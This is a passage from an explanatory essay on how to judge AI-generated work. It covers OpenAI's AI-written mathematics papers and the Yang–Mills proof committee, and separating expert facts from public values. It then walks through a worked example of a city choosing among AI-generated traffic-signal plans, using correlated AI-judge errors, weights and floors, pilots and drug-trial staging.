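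| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used GitHub, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Give the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing use, but not the prompts or the model's name |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published formal proofs of fewer than half of the main results, and promised more |
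| Say how the lab chose the problems and how many comparable ones it failed to solve | Gave statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Fund human understanding through independent non-profit bodies | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, without saying who would choose them |

The poor writing is partly excusable because AGMAI had asked for speed as well as readable papers, and OpenAI had only a week between the advice and the release to improve 722 of them. The short time doesn't explain the missing prompts, which OpenAI already had. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* adds that the company gave no specific computing times for individual problems. OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT replied that people should treat such claims as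 unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group with 752 members who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected most to the first row of the table. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, it accused OpenAI of overlooking the group's central request. AGMAI had warned that private models could create a two-tier system in which the labs leave other mathematicians behind. OpenAI replied that it needs to evaluate its internal models to build better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release this one. That is a reason for some private testing, but it doesn't show why the company had to test the model on thousands of research problems before anyone else could use it.

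News reports also made it unclear what the group had judged. Engadget described the results as confirmed by AGMAI, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits AGMAI's description of itself as advising on how companies present and release results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts within a day, which would have embarrassed a group that had vouched for them. Anyone who joins such a panel should ask that every announcement state what the panel did not check.

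### Five physicists and a secret proof

OpenAI gave another set of outsiders much more power. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes the announcement, which says that the model produced a written proof on 9 September and that OpenAI then waited for a Lean version, completed on 16 October. Instead of publishing the 1,147-page proof, the company then left it with a "shepherding committee".

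The Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* reports that OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form and chair the committee, and that he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The members are well qualified. For example, Jaffe and Witten, who sits on AGMAI, had written the official description of the problem. Hindustan Times quotes the committee as saying that before releasing the proof they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

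On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They withheld the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Woit reports that AGMAI had called for the proof's immediate release, so two panels of eminent people disagreed about what to do with it.

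The committee released everything it had on 25 November. In a statement that day, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. They explained that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof also failed to credit earlier work properly. They compared a short hold to the few days that the preprint server arXiv takes to examine submissions.

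Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a severe critic of the project, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy let OpenAI's claims stand unchallenged. A commenter on his post objects to the comparison with arXiv, because its moderators don't publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. The commenter has the better argument. The committee's findings are a good reason to check a proof before publishing it, but OpenAI had already publicised the result. A month's delay would have misled nobody if OpenAI had delayed the announcement as well.

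Experts still disagree about what the proof achieves. The prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. Everyone agrees that the mass gap is still unproven. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI hasn't met the existence requirement either, because Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless further work establishes the properties of what it constructs.

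The endless list 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on shows why such a proof may be too weak. A standard theorem guarantees that part of the list settles to a limit, but it doesn't identify the limit, which here could be 0 or 1. A physicist who approximates a theory on finer and finer grids can similarly prove that a limit exists while knowing little about it.

The committee's tests have not ended the argument. Woit repeated his complaint after the committee released the proof, while Witten calls the result a "very important milestone". The Clay Mathematics Institute, not Woit or the committee, decides whether a proof earns the prize it offers. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

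### Experts for facts, residents for values

In their November statement, Douglas and colleagues conceded that the group applying a policy of delay should not also set it. They wrote that physicists should discuss the policy openly, preferably through a professional society. The five knew enough to check definitions, but their power to make everyone else wait came only from OpenAI.

Their concession resembles a common proposal for dividing authority, in which experts judge the facts, the people affected judge the values, and a public body grants permission. For the ambulance plan, statisticians would forecast how many people would live or die. Residents of the towns and the valley would say whether the trade-off was fair, and the elected regional authority would decide whether to allow it. The developer would give evidence but have no vote.

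The usual objection is that facts and values don't separate so cleanly. In the classic version, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept one have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose an expert must call a water treatment "safe" or "unsafe", and let *p* be the chance that it is dangerous. Wrongly calling it safe would do harm *L*, and wrongly calling it unsafe would waste a benefit *G*. The expected loss is *pL* if she says "safe" and (1 − *p*)*G* if she says "unsafe". She should therefore say "safe" only if

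*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The treatment counts as safe if the chance of harm is below a cut-off, which is 10 per cent if the harm would be nine times the lost benefit and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times. An expert who puts the chance at 5 per cent would call the treatment safe in the first case and unsafe in the second, so what she presents as a fact includes a judgement about how much the harm matters.

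Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report that the chance is 5 per cent and let others choose the cut-off. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent is accepting the claim that it is 5 per cent. Rudner is right in principle, but Jeffrey's method still moves the biggest value judgement to people who can see that they are making it.

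That remedy doesn't cover judgements that experts make earlier, when they classify the evidence. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discusses slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Several groups of pathologists examined the same slides over the years and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out. A final probability wouldn't show which choice the experts made, so they should also report how the result changes if they classify the doubtful cases the other way.

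The division can also exclude people who know relevant facts. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain carrying radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that early predictions had relied on data from clay soils, although much of the affected land was acidic peat, which keeps caesium available to plants. Farmers had warned that an experiment with fenced-in sheep would fail because hill sheep do poorly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

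*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, sensibly recommends that analysts and affected people talk to each other throughout the analysis, beginning with what it should cover. In the ambulance case, someone from the valley might point out that the road floods every winter, which would change the forecast. The statisticians would still make the final decisions about the calculation, but other people could discuss it too.

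The proposal fits mathematics badly. The experts are also the people whose work the releases affect most directly, and no public body has to approve a proof before a company publishes it, whereas a regulator can forbid the use of a drug or a bridge. AGMAI could therefore describe a good release but couldn't require one. Journals, universities and funders have a little more power, since they can refuse to publish or reward work that ignores the standard.

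### Where future judges will come from

All these arrangements assume that competent judges will still exist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a meeting at OpenAI's offices in early August where leading mathematicians discussed what would be left for them to do. One of them, Daniel Litt, said there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost". If doing mathematics develops judgement, as the Leiden Declaration argues, students who stop writing proofs may never learn to find errors in them.

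Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine takes over a factory process, people stay to supervise it and step in when it fails. The first supervisors can do this because they used to run the process by hand. Later supervisors have never run it by hand, yet they must handle the cases that are too difficult for the machine.

There is some evidence of such a loss in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After the doctors began using AI regularly, the rate in examinations they did without it fell to 22.4 per cent.

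The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors were also experienced, so the result can't show what happens to people who train with AI from the start. Still, a drop of six percentage points is large enough to justify checking for similar losses elsewhere.

An organisation can test its reviewers' unaided judgement by regularly giving them cases with known answers and no AI help. It can also reserve some real work for people, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand when an autopilot could do it. This takes longer and may produce slightly worse results on those cases. A mathematics department might pay a student to spend three months proving a lemma that a model could prove in an hour, because in ten years the department will need someone who can tell whether a model's new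 definition is the right one.

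## Combining the findings into a decision

Testing a candidate solution, taking legal advice and asking the people affected often produce conflicting answers. A city might have a good simulation result, two engineers who disagree and an angry petition, and still have to approve or reject the plan. The case below follows one such decision from start to finish. The city, its plans and its figures are invented, but real AI systems already produce plans of this kind.

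### A plan that skips the Walk signal

Suppose the city asks an AI system to retime the traffic lights at 40 junctions, and the system generates 1,000 plans. In simulation, plan A shortens the average car journey by 12 per cent, partly by skipping the Walk signal in every second cycle at a dozen crossings. No engineer had suggested skipping the signal.

Each cycle now lasts 90 seconds and includes 10 seconds of Walk, so someone who just misses the signal waits 80 seconds. Under plan A they would wait 170 seconds. If people arrive at random and Walk is off for *r* seconds out of every *C*, the average wait is *r*²/(2*C*), so plan A would raise it from about 36 seconds to about 80.

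*EvolveSignal* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system that produced something similar. The system used language models to rewrite a standard program for timing traffic lights, and tested each version on one simulated junction in heavy traffic. After 300 rounds, the best program had cut the average delay by 20.1 per cent and the number of stops by 47.1 per cent. The most important change raised the longest permitted cycle from 130 to 240 seconds. Each cycle loses 16 seconds while the lights change, so a 240-second cycle wastes about 7 per cent of the time instead of 12. Long cycles usually mean long waits for pedestrians, but the programs were scored only on delays and stops per vehicle. Wang and colleagues leave fairness and safety to future work.

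The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* reports that a pilot of an AI traffic signal system in Pittsburgh reduced vehicles' waiting time by 40 per cent. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* adds that pedestrians noticed they were waiting longer, because the system's cameras mainly monitored vehicles.

The invented city starts with the easy questions. Novelty hardly matters, because the city wants to use the plan, not publish it. Its lawyers confirm that every Walk signal is long enough and that the plan meets the rules on disabled access. The city still has to determine whether the plan works and whether it is fair.

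### What a pass is worth

The city's engineers estimate from earlier batches that 10 of the 1,000 plans are good, meaning they would do what they claim on real streets without serious harm. Their simulation passes 90 per cent of good plans and 5 per cent of bad ones. Because there are 99 times as many bad plans as good ones, most of the plans that pass would be bad.

| | Good plans left | Bad plans left | Share that are good |
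|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check of the same quality | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| After a second check that passes every bad plan the first one passed | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |

Using odds makes this sum quicker. The odds that a plan is good start at 10 to 990, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If 50 of the 1,000 plans were good, one pass would raise the chance that a plan is good to 49 per cent.

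The same arithmetic applies to a checker that looks for bad items. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that search papers for made-up references. If 2 per cent of references are fake, only 4 per cent of those GPT-5.1 flags are fake, which implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a fake reference as a real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer fakes but raised far fewer false alarms, so 9.3 per cent of its flags were correct.

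### Checks that fail together

In the last row of the table, two checks do worse than one, because the second check removed a good plan and no bad ones. That is an extreme case, but partial overlap between checks is common. Suppose the city's second check is a different simulator that uses the same traffic counts. If those counts come from the school holidays, both simulators will approve plans that jam the roads in term time.

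If a second check is as good as the first and their errors on bad plans have a correlation of ρ, the second will pass a share 0.05 + 0.95ρ of the bad plans that the first passed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations among AI judges asked to choose the better of two answers. The average was 0.21 among ten judges built from five small models. The paper estimates that these ten provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

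More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and on one set of questions they were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

After two passes, the city's plan would have about a 40 per cent chance of being good if the correlation were 0.21, and about a 22 per cent chance if it were 0.56. Hossain and colleagues studied a different task, so these figures only illustrate how much the 77 per cent figure depends on independence.

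Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. Using a different kind of judge doesn't always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of models made for scoring shared many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by combining strong models with weaker ones. On one set of questions, though, a majority vote of the three strong models alone was slightly more accurate than a vote of the combined group, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5.

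The city can measure the overlap directly. Its engineers could spoil good plans in realistic ways and run several hundred of the spoiled plans through both checks. If the first check passes 20 and the second passes 12 of those 20, the second check adds little. They should repeat this test when they change the system that generates the plans, because *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that a checker's error rates can change with the generator.

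A better second check would rely on different information. An engineer could stand at the junctions in term time and count people and cars.

### Weights and floors

Suppose plans A and B both pass two independent checks. Plan B keeps the Walk signal in every cycle, but it makes each cycle 20 seconds longer and saves drivers less time than plan A. A panel scores each plan from 0 to 1.

| | Feasibility | Benefit | Fairness | Average, equal weights | Average, fairness counted twice |
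|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Plan B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Plan A wins if all the criteria have equal weight, but plan B wins if fairness counts double. The plans tie when fairness counts 1.25 times as much as each of the other criteria, so a modest change in one weight reverses the decision. If the council sets a *floor* for fairness, requiring every plan to score at least 0.4, plan A is eliminated regardless of its other scores.

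Equal weights imply that a certain amount of drivers' time is worth a certain amount of pedestrians' time, so they aren't neutral. *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) calculates that ratio for real streets. It estimates that the average wait at 168 junctions in Sydney is 10.4 seconds for vehicles and 39.8 seconds per crossing for pedestrians, if they all wait for Walk. Giving pedestrians an earlier signal at 95 sites would save them 440 hours and delay vehicles by 886 hours. With 1.2 people in each vehicle, the change is worthwhile only if a minute of a pedestrian's waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as a minute of a driver's or passenger's. The 2.42 comes from traffic data, but somebody has to decide whether pedestrians' time should count for that much.

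The scores also contain choices that the weights don't show. A benefit score based on vehicles treats a full bus like a car with one person in it, whereas *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) counts the people delayed, including those on foot. Fairness can also be measured in several ways, and *FairSCOSCA* (2026) lists studies that use the spread of delays and others that use the longest delay. A plan that makes everybody wait three minutes is perfectly fair by the first measure, because the delays are all equal.

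British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends setting weights by asking how much the difference between the best and worst options matters. Safety is important in a car, but it should get little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. The panel should therefore ask people how much it matters whether the longest wait is 170 seconds or 100, rather than how much they care about fairness in general. ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, from the Australian capital's government, advises against numerical weights and has teams rank criteria by importance in words. This avoids false precision but makes it harder to see when a small change of emphasis would reverse the result.

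A floor is better than a weight when a gain on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a plan that scored 0 for feasibility and 1 for everything else would tie with plan B under equal weights, even though nobody could carry it out. Floors also suit legal requirements, rights, and harms to people who get none of the benefit. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests removing options that miss an absolute minimum before comparing the rest.

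Weights work better than a floor when people would accept a bit less of one thing for more of another, such as a slightly longer walk to a much faster bus. A floor of 0.4 rejects a plan that scores 0.39 and accepts one that scores 0.41, but the score may not be that exact. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a plan whose true fairness is 0.3 will pass that floor about 16 per cent of the time. A limit in seconds is easier to measure and debate, so the council might set a maximum wait of two minutes. It should also check the present timings against the limit, because if they exceed it, the limit may be stricter than anybody intended.

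Choosing between a floor and a weight is a value judgement, and so is choosing the number. The elected council should make both choices, preferably before it learns which plan would benefit.

The city should also ask whether it has to choose between these two plans. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller on one simulated street cut pedestrians' average wait from 5.9 seconds with ordinary signals to 2.1, and coordinated the crossings so that vehicles stopped less often. This shows, at least in simulation, that pedestrians don't always have to lose when drivers gain. *EvoSignal* (2026), a successor to Wang and colleagues' system, keeps several programs with different strengths instead of a single winner, which gives officials more to choose from. The search can also penalise long waits heavily from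 the start, as *DeCoR* (2026) does. If the city builds in its two-minute limit, it should expect some plans with waits of 119 seconds, so the limit should be a wait it would accept.

### Whether to try it first

The council adopts the two-minute limit, which rules out plan A, and turns to plan B. The plan has a 77 per cent chance of being good. In units of £10,000, a good plan would gain the city 100 and a bad one would lose it 400, through traffic jams, injuries and the cost of putting things right. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth

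0.77 × 100 − 0.23 × 400 = −15.

The city would need a chance of more than 80 per cent to justify going straight ahead. Now suppose a pilot at four junctions costs 5, catches 90 per cent of bad plans and never rejects a good one. A bad plan then gets through only 2.3 per cent of the time, and the result is

0.77 × 100 − 0.023 × 400 − 5 = +63.

The pilot is worth far more than it costs, but not if the plan was already unlikely to be good. The table shows the same calculation for the lower probabilities worked out earlier.

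| Chance that the plan is good | Adopt at once | Pilot first, adopt if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (two independent checks) | −15 | +63 |
| 40% (errors correlated at 0.21) | −200 | +11 |
| 22% (errors correlated at 0.56) | −290 | −14 |
| 15% (one check) | −325 | −24 |

In the last two rows, the city should do neither. A council that wrongly assumed its two checks were independent might therefore expect to gain 63 from a policy that would lose it 14 on average.

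The calculation also fails if the pilot can't detect the harm. If the pilot catches fewer than about 22 per cent of bad plans, doing nothing is better than running it and trusting the result. This can easily happen when the harm is rare or slow to appear. Levinson estimates that the average pedestrian wait in Sydney is 29.8 seconds rather than 39.8 once he accounts for people who cross before the Walk signal. Longer waits may tempt more people to cross early. Like the extra deaths in the ambulance valley, extra injuries would probably be too rare to show up in a six-month pilot at four junctions, so the city should count people crossing on red instead.

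Benefits can also change slowly. Information Age's *AI-powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* quotes researchers who compare traffic to a gas that fills the available space. If faster journeys attract more drivers, much of the time saved may disappear after the pilot ends.

The same article describes a real trial planned for a single junction in Queensland, on the access road to a university car park. A trial there might show whether the equipment works, but it probably wouldn't show how well the lights suit elderly people crossing a busy shopping street. The invented city should include at least one of its most difficult crossings in its trial.

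Irreversible harm is a different problem because the pilot itself can cause it. The figure of 5 covers equipment and staff, but not the possibility that somebody dies during the test. Before starting on the street, the engineers could use cameras to measure how long people now wait before they give up and cross.

### How medicines do it

Drug regulators have used staged testing for decades. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide from the American regulator, describes these stages:

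| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a safe dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for effects and side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Monitor safety in wider use | – |

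Multiplying the percentages suggests that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Each later phase gives the drug to more people only after a smaller group has taken it. The early phases also raise the share of drugs entering the later ones that work. Suppose 30 per cent of drugs entering Phase 3 work, a trial succeeds for 90 per cent of those, and a useless drug succeeds by luck 2.5 per cent of the time. A drug that succeeds in one trial then has a 94 per cent chance of working. If only 1 per cent of the drugs entering Phase 3 worked, that chance would be 27 per cent.

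For more than half a century, the FDA usually wanted two successful trials before approving a drug. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the second trial protected patients in case the first had succeeded by chance. In February 2026 the agency's leaders, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that one good trial would normally be enough. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that the company must also supply confirmatory evidence, and that US law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997.

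Makary and Prasad argue that without attention to quality, "two trials may even provide a false assurance" (quoted in BioPharm International, 2026). They have a point, because two trials with the same flaw can both mislead, as two simulators with the same bad traffic counts can. But that is a reason to design the second trial differently rather than drop it. With the invented figures above, a second independent success would raise the chance that the drug works from 94 to 99.8 per cent. Whether that gain justifies the delay depends on how much harm a useless drug would do and how badly patients need a good one.

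The FDA also allows some drugs onto the market early. Under *accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, a company can rely on a measure that predicts a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but must confirm the benefit in a later trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. A city that adopts a signal plan because fewer people cross on red is similarly relying on a predictive measure, and it should count the injuries later.

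Pedestrians at a junction haven't agreed to take part in a trial, as patients in a drug trial have, so the city should at least put up signs and give people a number to call. The city's task is easier in another way, because engineers can switch a junction between the old timings and the new ones, whereas a patient can't undo a dose. If the engineers choose at random which weeks get the new plan, they can compare the two on the same streets with the same people.

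### The record to keep

Before the pilot starts, the city should write down what it has decided and why. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Claims | Plan B shortens the average car journey by 7 per cent, and nobody waits more than 100 seconds to cross. The system generated 1,000 plans. |
| Tests | The simulation and the street counts, with the date, data and known error rates of each. Nobody has tested the plan in snow. |
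| Judges | The engineers who ran the tests, the panel that scored the plans, and the council that set the two-minute limit. The supplier gave evidence but had no vote. |
| Dissent | One engineer thinks both checks underestimate traffic on match days. A disability group wants a limit of 90 seconds. |
| Conditions for reversal | The old timings return if any wait exceeds two minutes on three days in a month, or if crossings on red rise by a fifth. The duty engineer can switch back without asking the council. |

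The record should include the number of plans simulated, because the best of 1,000 is likely to fall short of its simulated score, an effect called the optimizer's curse. It should also list the conditions that were not tested, so that nobody later assumes they are safe.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells officials to record disagreements they can't settle and to test whether those disagreements would change the result. The disability group's objection would change the result, because plan B's longest wait is 100 seconds. The council may still go ahead, but it should say why it preferred the higher limit.

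An error in the guidance's worked example also shows why a record should include the raw scores. In the example, new weights move option C ahead of option A, but C's score on the first criterion appears as 40 in one place and 80 in another. If the score is 40, A wins under both sets of weights. Readers can find the error only because the guidance prints every score and weight, not just the ranking.

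The conditions for reversing the plan should include numbers, a date and a named person. "We will keep the plan under review" commits nobody to act, and people who have spent a year defending a plan tend to find reasons to continue it. The city should also keep the old timings in working order, because the engineer who wrote them may have retired by the time they are needed again.
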